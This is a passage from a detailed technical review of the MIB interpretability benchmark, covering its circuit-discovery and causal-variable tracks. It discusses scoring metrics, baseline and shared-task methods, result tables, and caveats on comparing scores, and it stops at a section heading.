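When two heads can stand in for each other, as backup heads do in the IOI circuit, both get low scores even though the circuit needs one of them. A small circuit may therefore leave both out and lose the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a related distortion in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. Ordinary patching gave the backup name movers an effect of 0.74 and the primary Name Mover Heads only 0.14. When they held components downstream of the patch at their original values to stop them compensating, the primary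 heads had the larger effect, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

That may not be the whole explanation, since GPT-2 small on IOI is also the only combination where exact patching wins. EAP-IG-inputs may also benefit from taking its gradients while the whole input is partly corrupted, because those runs resemble a heavily ablated circuit more closely than the intact model does. These scores don't directly test either explanation.

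Learned masks deal with interactions more directly because they train on many ablations at once. Their training objective can also closely resemble the benchmark's score. Vaidyanathan and colleagues make this point about Matryoshka Attribution (MAttr), a 2026 method that learns its ranking by ablating everything outside the circuit, which is also how faithfulness is measured. On twelve MIB task-model combinations, MAttr's circuits had a higher CPR than those from Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, mostly because MAttr's circuits overshot the full model's performance. Their average CMD was about 0.92, worse than that of MIB's random ranking of edges.

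## MIB's causal variable track: scoring whether a hypothesised variable has been found

For most tasks, the variable track scores an entry by its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level causal model predicts. The score depends on the entrant's method, whether the network has the hypothesised variable, and the input pairs tested.

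### From an uploaded featuriser to a score

The evaluator runs the network on a base input *b* and a counterfactual input *c*, and applies the entrant's featuriser F to the hidden vector from each run. The entrant has matched some of the resulting features to the variable, and the evaluator replaces their values from *b* with those from *c*. It then applies the uploaded inverse F⁻¹ and finishes the run on *b*.

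Arad and colleagues also let entrants upload code that picks the token position separately for each prompt. In a multiple-choice question, for example, the letter of the correct option may be the 20th token in one prompt and the 35th in another. The organisers' sample code, *mib-causalvariable-example / token_position.py*, has one function that returns the last token and another that finds the letter of the correct option. The second function requires information about which option is correct, so the researcher supplies part of the solution before the featuriser runs.

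Over a set D of input pairs, the score is

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ N(b, features from c) = H(b, variable from c) ]

where N is the network's output after the swap, H is the causal model's output after the corresponding swap, and the bracket counts 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the base is 17 + 25 and the counterfactual is 30 + 47. Adding the ones digits produces a carry in the base (7 + 5 = 12) but not in the counterfactual (0 + 7 = 7). With the carry set to 0, the causal model adds the base's tens digits to get 3, keeps the 2 in the ones place and outputs 32. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 32. An output of 42 would suggest that the swap did nothing, and an output of 77 would suggest that it copied the whole result of the other sum.

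Mueller and colleagues discard a pair if the model gets the base or the counterfactual wrong without any intervention. This keeps the model's ordinary mistakes from counting against a featuriser, but the scores then describe only the questions the model can answer. Gemma-2 solves 65% of the additions, so if its errors on the two sums were independent, about 42% of pairs would remain. Muratore and Mathis instead train on the model's own answers, including the wrong ones. On science questions, the subspace they found tracked the model's answers better than one trained on the correct answers.

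Because IIA uses only the causal model's final answer, the method also doesn't need an algorithm. Instead, the researcher lists the answers the variable can produce and gives a rule for which answer should follow a swap. With the same amount of data and training, the method performed about as well on MIB as DAS, which learns the directions to swap from the causal model's answers.

### Separating an answer's position from its letter

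MCQA and ARC share a causal model with two variables: the position of the correct option, from 1 to 4, and the letter printed there. The causal model looks up the position in a table and does not describe how the network works out, for example, that a box is brown. The test therefore covers only the last step, from "the fourth option" to "D".

In the example question, the correct answer is option D, in fourth place. MIB's counterfactuals change the correct option's position, the letters, or both. In the table, the new letters are M, R, T and W, and the correct option moves to first place.

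| Change in the counterfactual | Its own answer | Prediction if the position is swapped | Prediction if the letter is swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | A | A | A |
| Letters only | W | D | W |
| Both | M | A | M |

When only the position changes, the position and letter variables predict the same answer, so the test can't tell them apart. When only the letters change, their predictions differ, but the position variable predicts that the answer stays at D, so features that have no effect also pass as the position. When both change, the position variable predicts A, the letter variable predicts M, and swapping features that have no effect leaves the answer at D, so the test can distinguish all three.

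This also gives the two variables different baseline scores. If the three kinds of counterfactual count equally, features with no effect would score 0% for the letter but 33% for the position, because they pass whenever only the letters change. Copying the whole answer would also score 33% for the position, because it passes when only the position changes. An IIA of 45% is therefore a much weaker result for the position than for the letter.

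### Two kinds of pair for the carry

The causal model for addition splits both numbers into digits and computes a carry, which is the only one of its variables that MIB scores. The carry is 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, and 0 otherwise. (The paper's definition uses "greater than 10", which would wrongly exclude 3 + 7.) The tens part of the answer is the sum of the tens digits and the carry, and the ones digit is the sum of the ones digits, minus 10 if the carry is 1.

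Half of the test pairs use random counterfactuals, such as 17 + 25 with 30 + 47. In the other half, the carry changes. For example, the published dataset pairs 66 + 51 with 68 + 59, and 79 + 75 with 70 + 74. In both pairs, the tens digits of the two numbers and the last digit of the answer stay the same. Mueller and colleagues describe this half as leaving the carry unchanged, but the carry also changes in their example, 17 + 75 with 11 + 71, because 7 + 5 produces a carry and 1 + 1 does not.

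Such close pairs reduce side effects. If the proposed features also carry information about the tens digits, swapping them does no harm because both sums have the same tens digits. The disadvantage is that the predicted answer is always the counterfactual's own answer.

| Base | Counterfactual | Predicted answer | Answer if the swap copies everything | Answer if the swap does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
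| 17 + 25 = 42 | 30 + 47 = 77 | 32 | 77 | 42 |
| 17 + 25 = 42 | 48 + 36 = 84 | 42 | 84 | 42 |
| 17 + 75 = 92 | 11 + 71 = 82 | 82 | 82 | 92 |

The first two rows are random pairs, and the third is a close pair. Features with no effect pass on about half of the random pairs, those in which both sums have a carry or neither does. They fail on all the close pairs, so they score about 25% overall. Features that copy the whole answer pass on all the close pairs and almost none of the random ones, so they score about 50%. A score of 50% could therefore come from features that don't isolate the carry. Random pairs with different carries are the most informative because both kinds of features fail on them, but they make up only about a quarter of the test.

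### City attributes and the repeated name

MIB reports a single IIA for each city attribute (country, continent and language) instead of RAVEL's separate Cause and Iso scores. Swapping the whole vector changes all three attributes at once, which probably explains why the averages for this method are close to 50%.

On IOI, a score based on the model's answer could miss an intervention's effect, because inverting the identity of the repeated name in GPT-2 small lowers the average logit difference but leaves it positive. MIB's causal model for IOI therefore predicts the logit difference as a linear function of two variables, the repeated name's position and its identity. Each variable is positive if it matches the sentence and negative if an intervention has inverted it.

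Wang and colleagues' coefficients are 2.31 for position and 0.99 for identity. With these, the causal model predicts a logit difference of 2.31 + 0.99 = 3.30 for an unchanged sentence and −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32 after the position is inverted. If the network's logit difference after the swap is −0.5, the squared error is 0.82², or about 0.67. Mueller and colleagues fitted new coefficients to their own sentences and averaged the squared errors, so lower scores are better.

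| Method | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| DBM on raw dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DBM on principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole head outputs | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The baselines cover only GPT-2 small and search only its four S-Inhibition Heads, which Wang and colleagues had already identified. For the last row, Mueller and colleagues tried different ways of dividing the heads between the variables. The best division assigned layer 8, head 10 to identity and the other three heads to position. The variables are therefore already partly separate at the level of whole heads, and selecting features within the heads separates them further.

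The gain is clear for identity and small for position. Even the best scores correspond to a typical error of about 1.5 logits, which is larger than the effect of identity in Wang and colleagues' fit. Some of that error would remain even with perfect features, because the causal model predicts the same logit difference for all sentences with the same settings, while the actual difference varies between sentences. It isn't clear from the scores how much of the error is unavoidable.

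### Results at the best layer and on average

MIB's five baselines are DAS, three versions of DBM, and swapping the full vector. DBM learns a mask that selects features from a given list, and the three versions use the vector's raw dimensions, its principal components and the features of an SAE. For every task except IOI, Mueller and colleagues searched the residual stream at a few token positions in each layer and kept the best position. The table gives IIA in per cent, averaged over layers and kinds of counterfactual, with the best layer in brackets.

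| Task and variable | Model | DAS | DBM, raw | DBM, principal components | DBM, SAE | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, letter | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| MCQA, letter | Llama-3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| MCQA, letter | Qwen-2.5 | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| MCQA, position | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
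| MCQA, position | Llama-3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA, position | Qwen-2.5 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| ARC Easy, letter | Gemma-2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| ARC Easy, letter | Llama-3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| ARC Easy, position | Gemma-2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
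| ARC Easy, position | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Cities, continent | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Cities, continent | Llama-3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Cities, country | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Cities, country | Llama-3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
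| Cities, language | Gemma-2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Cities, language | Llama-3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma-2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The carry scores come from the latest version of the MIB paper, and Arad and colleagues use the same ones. The conference proceedings have very different figures for Gemma-2, including 56 (69) for DAS instead of 31 (35). A reader with only the proceedings would conclude that DAS has partly found a carry in Gemma-2. In the newer figures, every method's best layer scores below the 50% that copying the whole answer could achieve.

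The average score across layers and the score at the best layer can lead to opposite conclusions. For the MCQA letter in Gemma-2, the full vector has the highest score at its best layer, 100% against 97% for DAS, but it averages only 61% against 95% for DAS. The full vector would reach about 100% at its best layer however the network chose its letter, because after the last layer, the vector at the last token determines the next token by itself. Replacing that vector with the counterfactual's makes the network give the counterfactual's answer, and the evaluator has already discarded the pairs where that answer is wrong.

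The leaderboard entry *PLOT-DAS* shows how this can happen by accident. It searches for promising places in the network and then trains DAS only there. For the ARC letter in Gemma-2, its featurisers scored between 4% and 79% at the places it had chosen, yet the entry's overall score was 99.9%. The evaluator also tests the other token positions in every chosen layer, and swaps the full vector wherever an entry has no featuriser. One of those swaps, at the last token in layer 25, produced the 99.9%. The entry's notes disclose this and point out that the scoring rules allow it.

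A high score for the full vector is stronger evidence when the variable is the position. In Qwen-2.5, the full vector scores 99% at its best layer. Copying the answer letter would fail whenever the two questions use different letters, so the swapped vector must carry the position while the network still reads the letter from the base question. This is good evidence for the causal model, but it provides little information about the featurisers. DAS and DBM also score 99–100% at their best layers, because the position is already separate from the letter in that layer.

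Averaging over layers gives less credit to one easy layer, but the average can fall below 100% because of how the network works. The network computes a variable at some point and may stop using it later. For example, no method can find the position variable at the last token before the network has moved it there. Methods that search the same layers share this disadvantage, so the average is more useful for comparing methods than for judging a causal model. The best layer's score is more useful for judging the causal model, provided neither copying the answer nor leaving it unchanged could produce the same score.

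### What the lead of DAS shows

DAS has the highest average in 17 of the 18 rows. When only the best layer counts, it has the sole highest score in 11. Mueller and colleagues call the result unsurprising, because DAS is the only baseline that uses the causal model to create its features. DBM also trains on the causal model's answers, but only to choose among existing features.

DAS trains towards the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Selecting raw dimensions or principal components means selecting a subspace of the hidden vector, and DAS can choose any subspace of a given size, including those. With enough dimensions and perfect training, it would do at least as well on the training pairs. Its score is therefore better understood as an estimate of what a linear method could achieve with full knowledge of the variable. For example, for the MCQA position variable in Gemma-2, DAS averages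 77% and DBM on SAE features averages 51%. The 26-point gap measures how much of the available signal the SAE features and their mask failed to capture.

The estimate isn't a strict upper limit, because DAS uses a fixed number of directions and its training can fail or overfit. For the carry variable in Gemma-2, DAS reached only 35% at its best layer, below the 43–44% of all three versions of DBM. The argument also applies only partly to SAE features, since they don't correspond to a set of perpendicular directions.

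Mueller and colleagues also conclude from the gap between DAS and DBM on raw dimensions that directions which cut across the raw dimensions are generally better units of analysis. This seems too broad, because principal components also cut across the raw dimensions but have a higher average than the raw dimensions in only 2 of the 18 rows. The advantage seems to be limited to directions trained for the variable.

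A researcher who already has a causal model has good reason to start with DAS. But DAS can build a link the network doesn't normally use, as on CausalGym, so its features need further checks. Someone who wants to discover what a network represents has no causal model to train on, so they can't use DAS. The ranking is also of little help to them, because even the SAE scores depend on a mask trained with the causal model.

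### SAE features against raw dimensions

The most disputed result is that SAE features did not make variables easier to find in MIB. They should have helped, because researchers train SAEs to separate unrelated concepts that single dimensions of a hidden vector often seem to mix. But in all 16 rows with an SAE score, DBM's average was between 1 and 14 points lower on SAE features than on raw dimensions. At the best layer, SAE features scored higher in three rows, each by one point.

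Mueller and colleagues connect the result with AxBench, a 2025 benchmark in which SAEs struggled against simple baselines for steering a model (changing its behaviour by altering its activations). Even though MIB selects and swaps SAE features differently from RAVEL, SAEs still trail on all six city rows, but only by 1 to 4 points.

This result may not hold for SAEs trained on other data or with more features. MIB tested two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, whose training did not involve any of the benchmark's variables. An SAE learns features that help it rebuild vectors from ordinary text, where the position of the correct option in a four-way question may matter too little to get a feature of its own.

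The selection step may also put SAEs at a disadvantage. An SAE has far more features than the vector has dimensions, and on MCQA the mask that selects among them is trained on only 110 questions. But too little data can't be the whole explanation, because the gap is at least as large on ARC Easy (9 to 14 points, compared with 6 to 12 on MCQA), which has about 20 times as many training questions. The SAE features are still slightly behind on the city task, which has 100,000 training examples.

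Another possible cause is the part of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The evaluator restores this part from the base input, so any information in it about the variable keeps its old value, whichever features the mask selects. For the MCQA letter in Gemma-2, the SAE features reach 90% at their best layer and the full vector reaches 100%. The two swaps differ only in the features the mask leaves out and the part the SAE fails to reconstruct, so at least one of these must matter. We can't tell which from the score, but training a better mask would only recover the omitted features.

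IIA also doesn't measure whether a person can understand the selected features, which SAE users care about. A mask over raw dimensions gets full credit even if it selects hundreds of dimensions that have no clear meaning individually. An SAE feature can be useful because a researcher can look at the texts that activate it and notice a concept they hadn't thought to test. For example, researchers have used SAE features to stop a classifier from relying on an unintended signal, even though they had no data that isolated the signal. MIB only includes variables that somebody has already specified, so it doesn't test this use.

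Mueller and colleagues conclude only that MIB's results cast doubt on the usefulness of SAEs as featurisers for known causal variables. The evidence for this narrow claim is fairly strong, since it holds across two models and four tasks. These results give a researcher who knows the variable and has counterfactual pairs no reason to use an SAE before trying DBM on the raw dimensions.

### What a low score on the carry could mean

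On most MIB tasks, at least one method does well, which makes the other methods' scores easier to interpret. DAS scores 93% on the MCQA position variable in Gemma-2, so some linear subspace controls the answer almost as the causal model predicts. SAE features score only 65% on the same variable. Since a better subspace exists, the gap must come from the features or from how DBM selected them.

No method does well on the carry. The highest score is 65%, for DAS in Llama-3.1. Copying the answer would score 50%, so the features probably do more than copy, but they are far from isolating the carry. Mueller and colleagues see only faint signs of success. They suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a non-linear form that swapping directions or dimensions can't isolate. We therefore can't tell from the low score whether the hypothesis is wrong or the methods are too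 weak.

A network can add correctly without representing the carry separately. It might combine many rules of thumb, each covering some range of sums, or store the tens part of the answer with the carry already included. A model that writes a number from left to right has to predict carries, which come from the right. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) proposes that language models look only one digit ahead to do this, so they make mistakes when a carry comes from further away.

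MIB's two-digit sums can hardly distinguish the lookahead hypothesis from the carry algorithm, because one digit of lookahead is usually enough to solve them. An exception is 27 + 74 = 101, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the leading 1 depends on a carry from two places away. If a model that writes one digit at a time gets such a sum wrong, as the lookahead hypothesis predicts, MIB discards the pair, which removes some of the cases that could best tell the two explanations apart.

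The baselines may also have intervened at the wrong tokens. They cover only the last token of the prompt and the last token of the second number. Gemma-2 outputs each digit of its answer as a separate token, while Llama-3.1 outputs a short number as one token. When the carry changes an answer from 117 to 127, Gemma-2 still outputs "1" first, and the digit that differs comes second. It may compute that second digit partly at the "1" token, where the baselines never intervene. This could explain some of the difference between the two models, although Gemma-2 is also worse at addition.

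The IOI results show how much the choice of location can matter. PLOT-DAS trained the same kind of featuriser as the DAS baseline, but at three heads per variable chosen by its own search. Its squared errors on GPT-2 small were 16.0 for position and 5.16 for identity, compared with 2.20 and 2.08 for DAS at the heads known from earlier work. The entry's notes attribute the higher errors to how the search represents this task. Someone who saw only the 16.0 might conclude that GPT-2 small doesn't store the position of the repeated name.

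More entries of the same kind won't settle whether the carry exists. One useful control would be a network built to add with a carry, in the style of InterpBench. If DAS found the carry there but not in Gemma-2, the method would be a less likely cause of the failure, at least for carries stored in a similar way. Researchers could also score rival causal models on the same network with the same method and input pairs. If a variable for the whole tens part scored 95% while the carry stayed at 35%, the carry hypothesis would look wrong.

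## Later entries to both tracks, and where their gains came from

MIB's baselines were methods that predated the benchmark. The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition at a workshop on interpreting language models, invited other researchers to beat them. Arad and colleagues received eight methods from three teams for the circuit track, and two methods from one team for the variable track. The field was narrower than it looks from these numbers, because eight of the nine people on the variable team also belonged to one of the circuit teams, and four of the seven people on another circuit team had helped write the MIB paper.

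Several of these entries and some methods published in 2026 beat the baselines. Part of the improvement came from better ideas, and part came from more training, more tuning or comparison with a weaker version of the baseline.

### Averaging the scores of several methods

EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations all estimate the effect of patching an edge, but they may be biased towards different parts of the model. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore averaged the three scores for each edge, which they call a parallel ensemble. They also tried the maximum, which favours edges that any method ranks highly, and the minimum, which favours edges that all three rank highly, but the plain average worked best.

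Their sequential ensemble uses a cheap method to give a more expensive one a good starting point. The expensive method is edge pruning, which learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent. The procedure has four steps:

1. Drop the signs of the EAP-IG-inputs scores and rank the edges within each layer.
2. Turn the ranks into starting probabilities of keeping each edge.
3. Train the mask for 1,000 steps.
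4. Give each edge a sign again, since a mask value between 0 and 1 doesn't show whether the edge helps or harms. The sign comes either from EAP-IG-inputs or from a new gradient calculation.

A hybrid ensemble averages the resulting scores with those of the three EAP methods. The table compares the ensembles with EAP-IG-inputs and the other two teams' entries, using figures from Arad and colleagues. Each cell gives CPR (higher is better), then CMD (lower is better).

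| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 / 0.02 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 0.79 / 0.07 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 / 0.03 | 1.71 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.07 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
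| Path scoring | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in every column, though it ties for first in one. On IOI, its circuits favour the right name more strongly than the baseline's, but its CMD is no better, which means they don't match the full model more closely. Someone trying to explain how GPT-2 small chooses the name would gain little from the rise in CPR from 1.85 to 2.43.

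Averaging can also reduce performance. On MCQA, the parallel ensemble's CPR is 0.79, far below the 1.16 of EAP-IG-inputs and close to the 0.77 of EAP-IG-activations, the weakest of the three methods it combines.

Tuning may explain some of the gain. For each model and task, Mondorf and colleagues searched over ten settings of the sequential ensemble and kept the combination with the lowest CMD minus CPR on the validation data, which tuned the method directly on the benchmark's two measures. The rules allow this, and the private test set guards against settings that work only on particular examples. But the paper describes no similar search for EAP-IG-inputs, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the trained mask from that of the search.

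### Choosing different edges from the same scores

Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores and tried three changes to how the circuit is built from them. The usual greedy algorithm starts at the output and works backwards, adding the highest-scoring edges that lead into components already in the circuit.

Bootstrapping deals with edge scores whose sign changes from one sample of the training data to another. Across ten random samples, 9.1% of the edges in GPT-2 small received both positive and negative scores on IOI. Nikankin and colleagues resampled the training data ten times, calculated a confidence interval for each edge's average score, and kept the edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a threshold.

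The positive-negative ratio limits how many harmful edges can enter a circuit. With a budget of 100 edges and a ratio of 0.6, the 60 edges with the highest positive scores go in first, followed by the 40 remaining edges with the largest absolute scores.

Integer linear programming replaces the greedy algorithm with a search for the set of edges that has the highest total score. The set must stay within the budget, and every component in it must have an edge coming in and an edge going out, apart from the input and the output. Suppose, for example, that a circuit can have only two edges:

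| Route | Edge from the input | Edge to the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Through B | 6 | 1 | 7 |

The greedy algorithm starts at the output, so it takes the edge worth 3 and ends up with the route through A. Integer programming compares the routes' totals and chooses the route through B.

The combined changes made little difference. On the public test sets, integer programming with the ratio improved CMD in four of six cases, by at most 0.003, and worsened it in the other two. Integer programming with bootstrapping also improved CPR in four of six cases, but the only large gain was on IOI with Qwen-2.5, from 2.27 to 2.51.

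In tests of the separate changes on the validation data, bootstrapping alone raised CPR in all six cases, but its effect on CMD was inconsistent. On IOI, CMD improved from 0.056 to 0.035 with Gemma-2 and worsened from 0.025 to 0.285 with Qwen-2.5. Adding the ratio to integer programming changed CMD in only two cases.

In early experiments, integer programming found edge sets with much higher total scores than the greedy algorithm, but the circuits weren't much more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the scores are probably too inaccurate for better selection to help much. Adding up the scores may also be a problem, because even perfect scores for single edges would undervalue heads that can replace each other.

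On the leaderboard, an entry combining all three changes had a CMD of 0.45 on MCQA with Llama-3.1, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.09 for plain EAP. Its CPR of 1.22 was better than theirs.

### Scoring whole paths

Patching an edge changes what the receiving component computes, and the change then spreads along every route from there to the output. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead measure the effect of one complete path, from an input token to the logits. For a path through components *a*, *b* and *c*, they calculate

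Δa = f_a(x′_a) − f_a(x_a)

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

where f_b is the function that component *b* computes, x_b is its normal input, and x′_a is the counterfactual input to *a*. At each step, only the change caused by the previous component moves on. Adding Δc to the final residual stream gives the path's effect on the answer.

A model has far too many paths to test them all, so the search starts at the output and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. This assumes that extending a path never increases its effect. The assumption could fail when two extensions have large but opposite effects, because the partial path they share would have almost no effect and the search would drop both. To enter MIB, which scores edges, Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths that use it.

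On IOI with GPT-2 small, the method found 97.5% of the components in the published circuit and 47.6% of its edges, and its CPR of 2.24 was among the best. A version that removed paths instead of giving them counterfactual values had a CPR of only 0.72, which again shows the advantage of using the same ablation as the evaluator.

Path scoring looked like one of the best available methods on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen-2.5 it did only slightly better than a random ranking, with a CPR of 0.35 on IOI compared with 0.28. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges because Qwen-2.5 has more layers and therefore many more paths. A lower threshold might help, but would need more computation.

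### One baseline, several scores

Sources differ on the baseline's private-test score. Arad and colleagues present all their results as private-test scores, including a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG-inputs on IOI with GPT-2 small. Mondorf and colleagues list 1.85 as the public-test score and give 1.89 for the private test. Measured against 1.89, the hybrid ensemble still has a large lead, but the edge selection entry only matches the baseline it was meant to improve.

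When Nikankin and colleagues ran EAP-IG with greedy selection on the public test set, they got 2.49. On IOI with Gemma-2, they got 5.62, while the published figure for EAP-IG-inputs is 3.20. Different test examples are unlikely to explain such gaps, since Mondorf and colleagues' public and private scores for the baseline differ by at most 0.10. The implementations probably differ in some detail. Mondorf and colleagues also report that they couldn't reproduce the published baselines exactly.

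So changing how a method is implemented can raise its score by more than the hybrid ensemble's lead over that method. A new method's score is much more informative if its developers also ran the baseline with the same code on the same examples.

Arad and colleagues found no clear winner on the circuit track, because the best method depended on the measure. Many comparisons are also missing, because Nikankin and colleagues entered nine of the eleven combinations of model and task, while Mondorf and colleagues and Brunello and colleagues entered only the three compulsory ones. None of the entries has a score on the small IOI model with known edges, so the competition provides no evidence that any of them finds more of the true circuit.

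The organisers didn't compare running times either. They caution that a missing score may reflect limited memory, a shortage of GPUs or an approaching deadline rather than a slow method. Still, the hybrid ensemble needs three sets of EAP scores and a trained mask, and its advantage over EAP-IG-inputs might differ if both had the same computing time.

### Non-linear versions of DAS

The team on the variable track extended DAS in two ways. One version passes the rotated features through a small feed-forward network during training, which lets them combine in more complicated ways. The simpler version, called orthogonal, applies only the tanh function, which maps each feature to a value between −1 and 1.

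On the city questions with Llama-3.1, the orthogonal version raised the average interchange intervention accuracy from 75% to 84% for the continent, from 58% to 70% for the country and from 63% to 72% for the language. The version with the feed-forward network did about as well. On multiple-choice questions, the gains over DAS were at most four points. For the carry variable, the orthogonal version scored 53%, compared with 54% for DAS. The team submitted nothing for Gemma-2, ARC or IOI.

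One explanation for the low scores on the carry was that models might store it in a non-linear form. The lack of progress on the carry doesn't support that explanation, but trying a single tanh function tests only a small part of it.

The organisers advise caution about the improvements on the city questions, because a flexible enough featuriser can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't use. They ask for further checks that the model uses the features behind these improvements.

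Arad and colleagues state that the extra feed-forward network is present only during training. If the finished featuriser is still just a set of directions, ordinary DAS could in principle have found the same ones, and its lower score would mean that its training stopped short of the best solution. Training DAS for longer, or on more data, would be a simple way to test this less worrying explanation.

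### Training on the model's own answers

Muratore and Mathis reran the variable track in 2026 with a method called Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI). Like DAS, PSI learns a few directions in the hidden vector and swaps the values along them, but it trains towards a different target.

Suppose a multiple-choice question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the other labels 0.05. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these probabilities give the second option about 82% and the others about 6% each. PSI uses these percentages as a target, so the researcher doesn't need to know which option is correct. When PSI swaps the features into another question, the model should divide its probability among that question's four positions in the same way.

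For the carry, the researcher has to supply the two possible answers, such as 65 and 75 for 47 + 28. That requires knowing how a carry affects a sum, so PSI doesn't save much work on this task.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers. The columns marked "random" show results for swaps along the same number of randomly chosen directions, which Muratore and Mathis added as a baseline.

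| Variable | Gemma-2: random | DAS | PSI | Llama-3.1: random | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA, letter | 19 | 95 | 94 | 16 | 94 | 98 |
| MCQA, position | 33 | 77 | 76 | 33 | 77 | 80 |
| ARC Easy, letter | 18 | 88 | 95 | 17 | 88 | 97 |
| ARC Easy, position | 33 | 76 | 71 | 33 | 74 | 80 |
| Addition, carry | 26 | 31 | 38 | 26 | 54 | 52 |
| Cities, continent | 61 | 75 | 68 | 62 | 75 | 64 |
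| Cities, country | 50 | 57 | 54 | 51 | 58 | 54 |
| Cities, language | 55 | 62 | 59 | 56 | 63 | 60 |

The floors of 33% for the MCQA position and 26% for the carry are almost exactly what features with no effect should score. DAS scores 44 points above the floor on the position in Gemma-2, but only 5 points above the floor on the carry.

The floor matters most for the city questions. Half the test pairs ask about a different attribute from the one the swap targets, so the right result is no change, and a swap that does almost nothing passes easily. Of the 18 average scores for the three versions of DBM on these questions, 10 are no better than those of random directions. DBM on SAE features scores 64% for the continent in Gemma-2, compared with 61% for random directions. PSI also barely beats the floor for the continent in Llama-3.1. Its targets may be the problem, since the model's most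 probable answer was the correct continent on only 43.8% of prompts.

On IOI, where lower scores are better, leaving the model unchanged gives squared errors of 16.19 for the position of the repeated name and 5.39 for its identity. PLOT-DAS, a leaderboard entry, had only slightly lower errors, so its swaps must have had almost no effect on the model's answers.

Muratore and Mathis also found that the carry scores depend on how the model's answer is read. Gemma-2 needs several tokens to write a sum, and a swap can make the predicted sum more probable than the alternative without making the model write it in full. In one layer, PSI scored 46.3% under the benchmark's rule, which requires the predicted answer to appear in the model's output. It scored 71.3% when Muratore and Mathis checked only which of the two possible sums the model gave a higher probability. Some of the failure on the carry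 therefore comes from what the model writes after the swap rather than from the features.

### Equal data and equal training

At its best layer, PSI matched or beat the published DAS scores in 10 of the 12 comparisons on multiple-choice questions (MCQA), ARC and addition. But it had trained on more prompts and for more steps. Muratore and Mathis therefore retrained DAS with the same number of updates and training examples as PSI, for the MCQA position variable in layer 17 of Gemma-2. DAS then scored 91.7%, and three versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. This is good evidence that the methods are equally accurate there. It covers only one variable in one layer, so the larger differences on ARC might still come from the methods themselves.

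They used the same layer to find out what makes the benchmark's training data useful. MIB provides pairs of questions that its designers matched deliberately, along with the correct answer after each swap. Muratore and Mathis changed these ingredients one at a time:

| Source questions | Training target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MIB's pairs | correct answer | 91.40% |
| MIB's sources, shuffled | correct answer | 90.06% |
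| MIB's pairs | model's own probabilities | 89.94% |
| MIB's sources, shuffled | model's own probabilities | 89.87% |
| Only the 108 base questions, paired at random | model's own probabilities | 84.24% |
| All 383 usable questions, paired at random | model's own probabilities | 90.84% |

Shuffling the sources hardly changes the score, especially when the target is the model's own probabilities. Restricting the sources to the 108 questions that also serve as bases lowers the score by more than five points, and using all 383 available questions restores it. The variety of source questions therefore mattered much more here than careful matching of pairs. If two methods train on different numbers of source questions, a five-point gap between them may come from that difference alone.

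A high score can also depend on details that all the training questions share. Muratore and Mathis trained directions on questions with capital letters as labels, then tested them on other labels. With lowercase letters in both questions, every method moved the answer to the right position 100% of the time. When the question receiving the swap used the digits 1 to 4, the methods succeeded on only 45–49% of pairs, although the model normally answers such questions correctly 95% of the time. DAS and PSI gave similar results, so both had found directions that control the answer for letters but only partly for digits.

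### Correct answers or the model's answers

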